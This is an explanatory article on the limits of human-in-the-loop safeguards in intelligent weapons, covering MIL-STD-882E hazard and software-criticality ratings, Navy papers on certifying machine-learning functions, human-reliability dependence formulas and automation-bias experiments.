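# The limits of human-in-the-loop hazard mitigation for intelligent weapons systems

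## What does it mean to use a human as a safeguard in a weapon?

Human-in-the-loop hazard mitigation means using a person's judgment as one of the safeguards against a machine causing accidental harm. In a weapon, that person is usually an operator who must approve an attack, or who watches the system and can stop it. According to Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018), the Pentagon promised that a human would always have the final say on lethal force. In the same article, Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, warned that by the time a decision reaches the operator it is probably too late. His concern is more serious when the software has learned its behaviour from data or plans several steps ahead, because an operator can then approve the next action without being able to tell what it will lead to.

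### Hazard, mishap, risk and assurance

The terms used to judge any safeguard come from system safety, the branch of engineering that deals with accidents in complex equipment. US weapons programmes take these terms from the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012). The current issue of the standard dates from September 2023, according to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a reference page on defence procurement.

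An air-defence battery might have a radar, missile launchers, and software that classifies what the radar detects as friendly or hostile. If the software sometimes mistakes a returning friendly jet for an incoming missile, that tendency is a hazard, meaning a condition that could lead to an unplanned event causing death, injury or damage. The event itself, in this case shooting down the jet, is a mishap. Shooting down an enemy bomber that the crew meant to hit is not a mishap, however many people die, because a mishap is unintentional by definition.

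Risk combines the severity of a mishap with its probability. The Department of Defense uses four categories of severity, and a mishap that could kill even one person falls in the worst, "catastrophic". Probability runs from "frequent" down to "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million, with a separate level, "eliminated", for hazards that no longer exist. A matrix assigns a risk level to each combination of severity and probability. For a catastrophic mishap, the risk is high if the probability is frequent, probable or occasional, serious if it is remote, and medium if it is improbable. An operator who refuses bad shots makes the loss of a jet less likely but no less severe, so even an excellent operator can only reduce the risk to medium.

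Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that the risk is as low as claimed. It is separate from the risk itself. Two air-defence batteries might shoot down friendly jets equally rarely, even though one has thousands of recorded trials to support that claim and the other has only its manufacturer's word. The standard requires programmes to validate the effectiveness of every measure they select, by analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection. This applies equally when the measure is a person, so a programme that relies on the operator to catch the software's mistakes must have evidence that operators do catch them.

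### The order of preference among remedies

The Department of Defense also ranks the ways of dealing with a hazard "in order of decreasing effectiveness". For the battery, the ranking might look like this:

1. Remove the hazard by choosing another design. If the missiles cannot reach the altitude at which friendly jets fly, the hazard is gone.
2. Alter the design so that the mishap becomes less likely or less severe, for instance with a radar that separates jets from missiles more reliably.
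3. Add an engineered feature or device that interrupts the sequence, such as an interlock that blocks a launch at any aircraft transmitting a valid friendly signal.
4. Install a warning device, say an alarm that sounds when the target is inside a corridor reserved for friendly flights.
5. Fall back on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. The crew learn to check each target against the day's flight plan before they approve a launch.

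This ranking does not list human approval by name. Approval relies on the two lowest levels, because the operator's decision depends on what the displays and alarms show and on how well the operator has learned the procedure. One could argue for third place, since a launcher that cannot fire until somebody closes a switch does contain an engineered device, but the switch saves the jet only if the operator leaves it open at the right moment.

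A plausible reason for the ranking is that an interlock can fail but does not get tired or busy, whereas a crew must carry out a procedure afresh every time. The contents of an earlier edition, the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882C*, already list design for minimum risk first, followed by safety devices, warning devices, and procedures and training. The 2012 text recommends, but does not require, that programmes avoid using the lowest-ranked measures as the only remedy for a catastrophic or critical hazard. It also states that doctrine, training, warnings and cautions can never move a mishap to the "eliminated" level.

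The ranking is a general judgment about many kinds of equipment, so it does not prove that operators are poor safeguards in any particular weapon. The same standard also gives human control much more weight when engineers rate software.

### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the process of deciding to use force. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a person stops it. With the human out of the loop, it acts without anyone taking part at the time. The Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop* defines "on the loop" slightly differently, requiring a person to be observing the machine's decision and able to intercede.

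The first two arrangements differ when the operator does nothing, perhaps because of a distraction or a frozen console. A battery with a human in the loop then holds its fire, while one with a human on the loop shoots. Holding fire protects the friendly jet, but if the target is a missile, the people the battery defends may die.

These terms describe an arrangement but don't specify how good the human's control is. Someone who glances at a screen for two seconds before approving an attack is as much "in the loop" as someone who studies the target for an hour. As Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* points out, the terms are not universally agreed legal categories, and the degree of control depends on the system's design, its deployment and whether the operator can intervene before the attack.

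US policy hardly uses the phrase. Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) found only one promise of a human in the loop in all of the Pentagon's strategy and policy, and it concerned nuclear weapons. For other weapons the main text is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), whose categories turn on who selects the target:

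- An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous one whose design lets operators step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. This is the nearest US equivalent of a human on the loop.
- A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only the individual targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

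A specific group means something like one particular formation of enemy tanks, not all tanks of a certain model. So a munition that patrols an area and attacks any tank of that model it finds is autonomous, while a missile that an operator fires at one chosen tank is semi-autonomous, even if it steers itself the whole way.

A semi-autonomous weapon may therefore be unsupervised after launch. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, gave an example in his interview with Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. A pilot who believes that an enemy radar is a legitimate target launches a homing missile. After some distance the missile switches on its seeker, finds a radar and destroys it. The pilot is in the loop when choosing the target, but nobody controls the missile after launch, and the radar it finds may turn out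 to be on top of a school or a hospital.

Other governments classify these weapons differently. According to *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), a UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons adopted a report on 4 September 2026, though the article's subtitle raises the question of whether this was "consensus without agreement". The group's December 2025 draft (CCW GGE, 2025) covered combinations of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. It made no exception for systems whose target parameters a human had set beforehand.

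### Which systems count as intelligent

The categories above concern who chooses the target, regardless of the kind of software used. But the kind of software matters a great deal to the operator, who has to anticipate what it will do. An intelligent weapon system is a weapon, or a system that directs weapons, in which learned or planning software identifies, selects, recommends or sequences actions. Learned software gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer.

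Target recognisers are the most familiar kind. Horowitz described to Schneider a loitering munition (one that flies over an area in search of a target) with an image classifier that checks image after image until it finds a Russian tank. Some Ukrainian drones have a limited version, which takes over if jamming cuts the link to the pilot in the last kilometre. A Russian drone that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 may have had more autonomy. Outlook India, relaying a *New York Times* investigation, reported that operators had directed the drone towards the station and that its software then appeared to pick out what were probably propane tanks. The account is based on recovered wreckage and the judgment of Ukrainian commanders and outside experts.

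Engagement planners work out which weapon should fire at which target, and in what order. Cooperating drones divide a task among themselves, so each drone's actions depend on what the others have done.

Whether software that recommends targets to a headquarters counts as a weapon system is disputed. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, hold that it does not, since people decide whether to pass the targets on to those who operate the weapons. That distinction is sensible for arms policy, but it would leave out too much for the study of accidents, because a mistaken recommendation that everyone downstream accepts still leads to a strike on the wrong building.

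Older defensive weapons are borderline cases under the definition. The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that protects ships, can select and shoot at incoming missiles by itself, but Horowitz classes such systems as mostly deterministic, old-fashioned AI. Their history is still relevant because the operator has much the same job as with newer weapons. Hall (2017), an analyst on the US Joint Staff, wrote in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* that the track record of these systems pointed to a need for safeguards against civilian casualties, premature fire and fratricide (killing one's own side).

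### The conditions of intervention

For the operator of the battery to save the friendly jet, six things have to be true on the same occasion.

- The operator notices that this target needs a second look, although most of the others do not.
- The operator understands what the system is about to do and on what grounds, for example that the label "missile" rests on speed alone.
- The operator can foresee what an approval will lead to. With an autonomous weapon this may be impossible in principle, since, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, the person operating it may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. Hall observed in 2017 that operators were finding it increasingly difficult to predict how a system would perform against an enemy who adapts.
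- There is time to do all this before the shot. The Patriot air-defence missile and the Phalanx can both detect and fire at threats faster than any human.
- The operator has the authority to overrule the system, in practice as well as on paper.
- The operator has a working means to act, such as a radio link that the enemy has not jammed and a stop command that still has an effect after launch.

If any one of these six conditions fails, the person cannot be relied on to prevent the mishap. Suppose, for illustration, that each condition held 90% of the time, independently of the others. All six would then hold about 53% of the time (0.9⁶). Real conditions are not independent. A rushed operator, for example, both notices less and understands less. When failures occur together like this, all six conditions hold more often than the calculation suggests, but the safeguard can still be much less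 reliable than any single condition.

Putting a person in the loop helps with the last condition, because refusing a launch only requires leaving the switch open. It does not help with noticing, understanding or foreseeing. The Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* disputes the related intuition that higher stakes call for more human approval. It argues that oversight can work as a backstop where errors are visible, decisions can be revisited and delay is tolerable, but that a crisis tends to remove these conditions. This argument is about settings in general, so how well it applies to a given weapon depends on how much time and information the operator actually has.

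### Three reasons for keeping a human

People want a human in the loop for different reasons. CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2021) separates safety and risk from the legal, ethical and moral questions. Several of these worries arise partly because autonomy puts more distance, in time, space and understanding, between a human decision to use force and its consequences, as SIPRI (2020) describes in work with the International Committee of the Red Cross.

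One reason to use a human as a safeguard is legal responsibility. The law of war requires people to be accountable for an attack, and Horowitz told Schneider that this applies as much to a bow and arrow as to an autonomous weapon. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents* cautions that accidents are a broader problem than the "responsibility gap" that has been the focus of debate, and that the usual ways of ensuring responsibility may not manage accidents effectively.

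Another reason is moral judgment. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reported that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has called the autonomous targeting of people by machines a moral red line, and that the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, has called such systems morally repugnant. Someone who holds this view would still object even if the machine made fewer mistakes than a soldier.

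The remaining reason to keep a human in the loop is to prevent mishaps, which makes the human a safety measure like an interlock or an alarm. An article in War on the Rocks calls this the primary reason for most people who want a human in the loop. It argues that whether the human helps is a factual question, and that if a weapon works better without one, keeping one for safety will be very hard to justify. CNAS disagrees, arguing that a failure could have far greater consequences in an autonomous weapon than in an equivalent weapon with a human in the loop. Each could be right about different weapons, and only evidence about operators and machines can show which ones.

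That evidence has little bearing on the other two reasons. A commander who sets the battery to fire automatically may have to answer for the loss of the jet even though nobody could have stopped the missile in time. An interlock can save the jet without anyone exercising moral judgment.

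## How does human approval lower a weapon's software safety rating?

US weapons engineers rate software by how much harm a failure could do and how much control the software has over the hardware. Requiring an operator to approve each shot reduces that control. Adding an approval step can therefore improve a target recogniser's rating and reduce the number of analyses the programme must complete, without changing the recogniser. Two 2021 papers by Navy researchers recommend this step for learned software, partly because such software cannot pass the most demanding of those analyses.

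### Why software gets no failure probability

Engineers need a probability to place a hazard in the risk matrix. For a mechanical part, they can estimate one by testing many copies and counting the failures. The Department of Defense rejects this approach for software in MIL-STD-882E. It calls determining the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" and rules out using historical data because most software is specific to one application. A missile's fuel valve resembles those in earlier missiles, but engineers can learn little about a new fire-control program from the record of an earlier one.

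Software also doesn't wear out the way a valve does. A conventional program that mishandles one combination of speed and altitude will mishandle it every time, so its failure rate depends on how often that combination occurs in flight, which nobody can work out from the program alone.

Engineers therefore look at the software's degree of control instead of its failure rate. This is a reasonable response to missing data, but the resulting rating measures neither how often the software is wrong nor how often the operator catches a wrong label. A recogniser that mislabels one target in ten gets the same rating as one that mislabels one in ten thousand, if both do the same job in the same weapon.

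### From a hazard to a list of tasks

The process starts with a functional hazard analysis. *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), the Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' guide to applying the standard, sets out the steps. Engineers list everything the system can do, including undocumented functions. For each function, they work out what would happen if it failed to run, gave a wrong result, or ran at the wrong time or in the wrong order. The worst consequence sets the severity. Engineers judge severity before counting any safeguards, so an operator's approval cannot lower a failure's severity from catastrophic to marginal.

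They then place the function in one of five software control categories, where a lower number means more control:

1. Autonomous: the software controls hazardous hardware, and there is no planned way for anyone or anything to detect a fault and intervene safely before the mishap.
2. Semi-autonomous: the software controls the hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene. This category also includes software whose display requires an operator to take a set action immediately to prevent or control the mishap.
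3. Redundant fault tolerant: the software issues a command, but a "control entity", such as an operator, has to complete it. The system also has redundant, independent mechanisms for each defined hazardous condition. Software that supplies safety-critical information for critical decisions belongs here too, if it has the same kind of backup.
4. Influential: the software gives the operator safety-related information, but avoiding a mishap does not depend on the operator doing anything.
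5. No safety impact: the software neither controls hazardous hardware nor supplies information that matters for safety.

Severity and category together give the software criticality index:

| Software control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
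| 4 Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index determines the level of rigor, which is the minimum set of analysis and test tasks. It also determines what the programme must record if it leaves those tasks unfinished:

| Index | Required tasks | Risk on record if tasks are unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing | High |
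| 2 | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design; in-depth safety testing | Serious |
| 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing | Medium |
| 4 | Safety testing | Low |
| 5 | None | Not a safety matter |

Code analysis is required only at index 1. According to the Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities, reviewers check, among other things, whether the programmers interpreted the requirements correctly and whether the logic is accurate and as simple as possible. They also look for unused code, unintended functions, and corrupted data that could lead to a wrong decision.

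Skipping tasks does not automatically stop a programme. If the index 1 tasks are incomplete, the programme manager must choose between paying for the missing work and preparing a formal assessment so that the responsible authority can accept a high risk. At index 2 the choice is the same, but the risk is serious rather than high. Accepting either risk requires the formal agreement of a representative of the forces that will use the weapon.

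### One recogniser, three arrangements

Suppose an air-defence battery has a machine-learning recogniser that labels each radar track as a missile or a friendly jet. Labelling a jet as a missile could kill its pilot, so the severity is catastrophic no matter how the crew uses the recogniser.

If the battery fires as soon as the label "missile" appears, too fast for anything to intervene, the recogniser is in category 1 and gets index 1. If the battery waits several seconds, so that an independent safety mechanism can stop the launch, the recogniser moves to category 2 but keeps index 1, and the programme must still do a code analysis.

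If the battery cannot fire until a crew member approves, and it also has the redundant mechanisms that category 3 requires, the recogniser gets index 2. Its training data and errors are unchanged, but the code analysis is no longer required and the default risk for unfinished work drops from high to serious.

For a catastrophic mishap, then, the only step between these categories that changes the index is the one from 2 to 3. Putting a human on the loop therefore leaves the index unchanged, but putting one in the loop can change it by one level.

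### The Navy papers' case for adding a person

The Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity, which certifies the safety of US Navy weapons, funded a study of how to analyse learned functions. The resulting paper, *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards, 2021), found no difficulty in rating such a function, because severity, category and index are the same whether or not the function is learned. The difficulty comes with the index 1 tasks, which include code-level analysis and tests that exercise every decision in the code. Such tests reveal little about a recogniser, because its behaviour comes from training. The paper concludes that a programme probably could not complete all of these tasks for a learned function that could cause a catastrophic mishap.

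Nagy and Sivapragasam argue that, until someone develops better methods, the most effective way to gain confidence is to make the learned software less significant for safety. Programmes can do that by lowering the severity of the possible mishap or by reducing the software's control. A missile is hard to make less lethal, so they concentrate on control. They treat category 3 as the best available rating for a function that could cause a catastrophic mishap and that either controls hazardous hardware or supplies safety-critical information. They probably rule out category 4 because it covers "safety-related" information, a term that the standard elsewhere reserves for marginal and negligible mishaps.

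A human is only one of the remedies in the paper. Its first three recommendations add columns to the hazard analysis:

- Engineers establish whether a function really is learned, by checking whether its developers built it from approximated data or from a sample of a larger population.
- They explain why conventional code could not do the job.
- They document how the design can or cannot include a human in the loop, or conventional hardware or software, as a check on the learned function.

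A programme that cannot provide any such check has to document the function's limits, including its expected success rate, the source of its training data and whether an independent party will review that data.

Nagy and Miller (2021), in *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*, point out that an algorithm that is right 90% of the time may be fine for recommending shoes, but not for telling a missile launcher from a church steeple or a hospital tower. A critical function requires a code check, which they consider impractical for learned software. But if the designers can involve a human, the function is less critical and "no code check is required". In their view, this solves the problem of evaluating critical learned functions.

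### Interdependence analysis

To decide where to add a person, Nagy and Miller use interdependence analysis to find the points where a person could usefully support the machine. The technique comes from Coactive Design, a method for designing human–robot teams.

The analyst breaks a mission into tasks and subtasks, then into the capacities each one needs, such as identifying a person from a camera image. The analyst then rates every team member on each capacity by colour. Green means the member is able to do it, yellow means the member is less than perfectly reliable, orange means the member has some capacity but not enough, and red means the member has none. The colours show where the team has several ways to complete a task and where a single failure would end the mission.

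The analyst then examines how the human and the machine can work together on each capacity, using three properties:

- Observable: the human can see what the machine is doing, for example its location and current state.
- Predictable: the human can tell what the machine will do next, for example from a display of its planned route.
- Directable: the human can change what it does, by approving, cancelling or taking over.

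Observability, predictability and directability overlap considerably with the conditions of intervention. Observability helps an operator notice and understand, predictability helps with foresight, and directability provides a means to act. Time has no separate column, although Nagy and Miller list a pace that overwhelms the decision process among the root causes of failure.

Both papers apply their methods to a fictional mission in which two robots carry hazardous packages to one recipient. Delivering a package to the wrong person is a catastrophic mishap. A neural network recognises the recipient, and the user has a control screen to check the recipient visually, cancel the delivery, drive the robot manually, or switch from the learned method to a traditional one. Nagy and Miller judge that a human on the loop who checks "the identity as seen by the robot" reduces the network's autonomy.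 They add that this may not be feasible in other systems, whose owners may have to accept the risk.

The mission planner also includes a simple learned classifier that chooses the planner's inputs. The paper suggests that an evaluator could rate the classifier's criticality as relatively low because people can see its statistics on the screen, run it again or enter data themselves.

Nagy and Miller acknowledge that the colours are subjective and that the fictional control screen is better than evaluators should expect from real systems. People can also introduce errors, a problem the paper leaves to training. Nagy and Miller say the technique does not completely solve the problem of evaluating learned components. They also say that "final approval authority is meaningless" unless the user has grounds for confidence in how the algorithm handles real-world problems such as missing data, because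 without those grounds the person is not really reducing the software's autonomy.

### Does an approval step meet the definition of category 3?

The claim that human involvement removes the need for a code analysis is broader than the standard's wording supports. The delivery robots' user, for example, watches the recognition step and can cancel, but the robot does not wait for the user to complete the command. This fits category 2 better than category 3. Because the possible mishap is catastrophic, the neural network would still have index 1 and require a code analysis.

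Even when the operator must complete the command, Category 3 also requires redundant, independent mechanisms for each defined hazardous condition. The Department of Defense explains that there should be redundant sources of safety-significant information, and that the backup must be able to respond within any time-critical period.

Independence matters because a check is useful only when the machine is wrong. Suppose the recogniser mislabels 10 of every 1,000 friendly jets as missiles. An operator who also sees each aircraft's transponder reply and the day's flight plan might catch nine of those errors, so the battery would shoot down one jet in 1,000. An operator who sees only the recogniser's label and confidence score would see "missile" in all ten cases, probably with a high score. This operator might catch one error, and the battery would shoot down nine jets. Both operators have the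 same approval switch, but the second check has much more dependence, meaning that it tends to fail in the same cases as the machine.

An operator with no other source of information is therefore hardly an independent mechanism, and a battery that relies on that operator alone should not qualify for category 3. Nagy and Sivapragasam recognise part of this problem when they note that category 3 is harder to reach for learned software, because the learned function may be the only system that reviews the data and makes decisions from it. A second sensor or the friendly-signal interlock would be a much stronger basis for the rating.

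Some arrangements that look like human control stay in category 2 by definition. Suppose the recogniser sounds an alarm when it detects a friendly jet, and the crew must immediately press "hold" to save it. If the software misses the jet, there is no alarm and the launch goes ahead. The standard places such displays in category 2, on the assumption that the crew has enough time to respond. (Its wording is that the time available does not exceed the time required, which is presumably a drafting slip.) If the crew doesn't have enough time and nothing else can intervene, category 1 fits better.

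The engineers who assign the category must therefore use a lot of judgment. The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities call an accurate assessment imperative, but the matrix does not require a figure for how independent the operator is. A programme that cannot complete the index 1 tasks also has an incentive to interpret category 3 broadly.

### Lower risk or fewer tasks?

The Department of Defense states that the criticality matrix "is not an assessment of risk". The index determines how much work the programme must do before anyone can assess the software's contribution to risk. According to an appendix to the standard, a low index number does not make a design unacceptable, and the matrix does not account for the likelihood of a mishap. By itself, then, a move from index 1 to index 2 means fewer required tasks.

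There is still a good engineering case for the lower rating. It makes sense to demand less analysis of a component when something else can stop its errors from causing harm, and engineers treat ordinary software the same way. The code analysis also wouldn't reveal much about a learned recogniser, so a programme loses little information by dropping it. An operator who refuses even a few bad shots prevents deaths. Index 2 keeps the in-depth safety testing, and the interdependence analysis directs attention to the operator's screen and controls, which designers can improve. Insisting on index 1 might only produce paperwork, or keep a useful defensive weapon out of service.

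This case is persuasive about the code analysis but weaker about what replaces it. The programme relies more heavily on the operator with a learned recogniser than with conventional software, because approval has to make up for evidence that nobody can obtain, rather than supplement code that reviewers can at least read. Changing the index does not by itself add any test of whether the operator can do the job, so the only remaining safeguard is the standard's general duty to validate every safety measure.

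The tasks that remain at index 2 are not straightforward either. One concern in Nagy and Sivapragasam's table of stakeholders' concerns is what it means to analyse architecture, design or code when even the developer has only a limited understanding of how a neural network works. Index 2 removes only the code analysis, so the concern still applies to architecture and design. Human approval also relies on the soldier or sailor using the weapon to doubt the machine, but the table describes this person as assuming that the AI system is safe and being unaware of the lack of safety rigor.

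Two other tools give a better idea of the risk than the index does. One is a set of example criteria in the standard's appendix, which is guidance and not mandatory. It applies to a software defect that appears in normal or credible off-normal operation, and it counts the independent safeguards that remain against a catastrophic or critical mishap:

- With no independent interlock left, the risk is high.
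- With one independent interlock or human action left, it is serious.
- With two left, it is medium.
- With three left, it is low.

A battery would therefore be rated "serious" if its recogniser is known to mislabel jets and its only other safeguard is the approving operator. If the operator's check is not independent, the rating should arguably be "high".

The other tool is a fault tree, a diagram that combines the probabilities of separate failures into the probability of a mishap. The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities advise engineers who build a quantitative tree to set the probability of software failure to one. This shows how much the rest of the design can prevent when the software fails, without implying that it always does. If the operator is the only other barrier, the probability of a mishap equals the operator's miss rate. An operator who misses one wrong label in ten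 gives a probability of 0.1, which falls in the worst band, "frequent", on the standard's example scale. To reach "remote", the operator would have to miss fewer than one in a thousand.

These figures exaggerate the danger of a recogniser that is usually right. But when engineers have no defensible failure rate for the software, the figures show how heavily a programme relies on the operator.

The lower rating also affects what officials see. If the recogniser stays at index 1, the missing code analysis is recorded as a high risk that somebody has to accept. A separate entry is no longer required once the programme moves the recogniser to index 2 and completes the index 2 tasks. A careful engineer could still add one, because the appendix advises treating insufficient evidence as a risk. Where the operator's independence is doubtful, it would be more honest to keep index 1 and ask for formal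 acceptance of the risk.

### The state of the standard

The categories and tables above come from the 2012 text. The September 2023 issue (Change 1) mainly added civilian protection. According to *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023), the purpose was to make safety reviews of future weapons consider features such as a pre-planned way to abort an attack after launch. Such a feature could extend the time in which an operator can act. Hales's summary lists a definition of civilian harm among the changes but mentions no change to the software tables.

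A larger revision has been under discussion since 2021, when the Pentagon set up a working group to decide whether to revise the standard, cancel it or adopt a non-government one. The group identified 31 possible replacements, found only one worth a full evaluation, and decided against it in December 2022. DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that the group's technical members had listed 62 gaps in the standard by October 2024. Their slides do not describe the gaps, so it is unclear how many concern learned software, though the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office is represented among the group's specialists. If the working group recommended a revision F and the Defense Standardization Council approved it, the Air Force would prepare it in increments, with a revision G to come later.

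Change 1 still appeared to be the current issue in mid-2026. GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), an entry in a commercial catalogue of standards, listed it as active and most current in June 2026, and AcqNotes still linked to it in August. Neither is an official register, so both may lack a newer revision, and separate guidance on AI might not appear in either. In 2021 Nagy and Sivapragasam wrote that no guidance existed on how to analyse the safety of learned functions. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued any since.

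## How often do people catch a machine's errors?

People often miss a machine's errors, even when the correct information is on the same screen. In one experiment, students who worked with an automated aid missed about 41% of the events that the aid failed to report, while students without the aid missed 3% of the same events. A software criticality index doesn't include a miss rate, so a programme that relies on an approving operator has to find one elsewhere. Experiments give some idea of what raises or lowers the rate, but their participants were mostly students and members of the public, with some pilots, rather than weapons crews.

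### The arithmetic of a second check

When a system recommends attacks and a person has to approve them, a wrong attack goes ahead only if the machine makes an error and the person misses it:

rate of harmful actions = machine's error rate × chance that the person misses an error

In an invented example, a targeting system makes 10,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and its operator misses 5% of the wrong ones. Five wrong attacks go ahead instead of 100, so on paper, adding a person has made the system 20 times safer.

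This only works if 5% is the chance that the operator misses an error the machine has made. An engineer could easily measure instead how often the operator misidentifies a target when working alone. The two figures are the same only if the cases the machine gets wrong are no harder for the operator than any others, and if the machine's answer doesn't sway the operator. Neither is likely. A friendly jet flying low and fast with a broken transponder is hard for anyone to identify, and the operator has usually seen the label "missile" before deciding.

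### Putting a number on dependence

Dependence, the tendency to fail in the same cases, also arises when one person checks another's work. Swain and Guttmann gave formulas for this in 1983, in Sandia National Labs' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. Their formulas deal with two successive human actions, for example when one worker sets a valve and another checks it. If k is the chance that the second person would fail without any influence from the first, then the chance that the second fails after the first has failed is:

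chance of missing the error = w + (1 − w) × k

The weight w runs from 0 to 1. One way to read the formula is that the checker simply goes along with the error on a fraction w of occasions, and on the rest checks as well as they would alone. The handbook has five levels of dependence, each with its own weight. For the invented operator, who would miss 5% alone, they give these results:

| Dependence | Weight w | Chance of missing an error | Wrong attacks, out of 100 errors |
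|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 5% | 5 |
| Low | 1/20 | 9.75% | about 10 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 18.6% | about 19 |
| High | 1/2 | 52.5% | about 53 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100 |

At high dependence, a more careful operator makes little difference. If the operator's own miss rate fell from 5% to 1%, the number of wrong attacks would fall only from about 53 to about 51. With the same operator, reducing dependence from high to low would cut wrong attacks to about 10. An independent source of information, such as the jet's transponder reply, would therefore help much more than extra diligence.

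The fault tree in the previous section needed an operator who misses fewer than one error in a thousand. But even at low dependence, the formula gives a miss rate of at least one in twenty.

Analysts use their judgment to choose the level of dependence, considering how closely the two tasks are related in function, time and space. The handbook treats both zero and complete dependence as unusual between two people, with zero the more unusual. An operator who reads the recogniser's label on the recogniser's own screen and approves it seconds later seems to belong near the high end.

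The exact weights in the handbook's method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), deserve little confidence. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that Swain and Guttmann assigned them without a documented technical basis and recommended revising them as data came in. Analysts still use the original values more than four decades later.

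Yang and Park made a first attempt to replace the handbook's weights, using the errors of student operators starting up a simulated nuclear reactor. Their estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from about 20% to 100%, all above the handbook's value for moderate dependence. Each estimate rests on only one or two trials, out of 12 to 16, in which both actions failed. Every listed pair had at least one double failure, so the list may leave out pairs with little or no dependence.

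These formulas were made for two people, so applying them to a person checking a machine is also an analogy. They are most useful for seeing how quickly the benefit of a second check disappears. To find out how much people depend on a machine, researchers have to give them the same task with and without one.

### Students with an automated aid

Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment of this type with 80 undergraduates, evidently the one she published with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick as *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the result as a warning about modern cockpits.

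Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. There were 100 of these events in just over an hour. Half the students also had an automated aid, which announced events and recommended what to do. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Skitka told the students that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always right.

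On the six events where the aid stayed silent, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%), while students who had never had an aid missed 0.18 (3%). (The report's discussion gives the first group's accuracy as 65%, but 2.44 misses out of six is 59% accuracy.) These are errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the machine didn't report it. An operator in an air-defence battery would make this error by failing to notice that an aircraft was friendly because the alarm for friendly aircraft didn't sound.

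The comparison gives a rough estimate of dependence. Raising the miss rate from 3% to 41% requires a weight of about 39% in the handbook's formula, which is between moderate and high dependence. The report's other figure gives a weight of about 33%, which is in the same range.

Students made even more mistakes with the six wrong instructions, following an average of 3.92 of them (65%) although the gauges or the map showed that the instruction was wrong. Only one student resisted all six, and 23% followed every one. These are errors of commission, similar to an operator approving a shot at a friendly jet because the screen labels it a missile. Skitka could not calculate a dependence weight here, since people without an aid have no wrong instruction to follow.

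Both are examples of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or its silence, instead of checking for oneself. The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it detected about 81% of events when it detected 94%, so a general awareness that a machine can be wrong evidently doesn't make people check it. Those who felt that the aid took over responsibility for watching the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

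Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for those without it, even though they made one kind of error much more often. The overall score is a poor guide for a weapon, because some mistakes are worse than others. A few more correct launches may not make up for shooting down one more friendly jet.

In a separate study, Skitka gave 70 students a written scenario in which an aircraft had engine trouble and the computer and the gauges disagreed about which engine to shut down. After reading how reliable each source was, the students generally chose the more reliable one and showed no overall preference for the computer. This suggests that the students who followed wrong instructions in the simulator acted before looking at the gauges, rather than weighing the gauges and rejecting them. However, the written scenario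 had no joystick and no time limit, so it removed much of what makes checking difficult.

Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* goes further and argues that the main risks of military AI come from how people use and over-rely on it, rather than from the technology. However, halving the machine's error rate reduces harmful actions as much as halving the operator's miss rate, provided that the other rate stays the same. It may not, since a more reliable machine can make its operator less watchful.

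### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used a task much closer to the battery operator's. It asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds, each participant judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and some or all of the aircraft's distinguishing features hidden.

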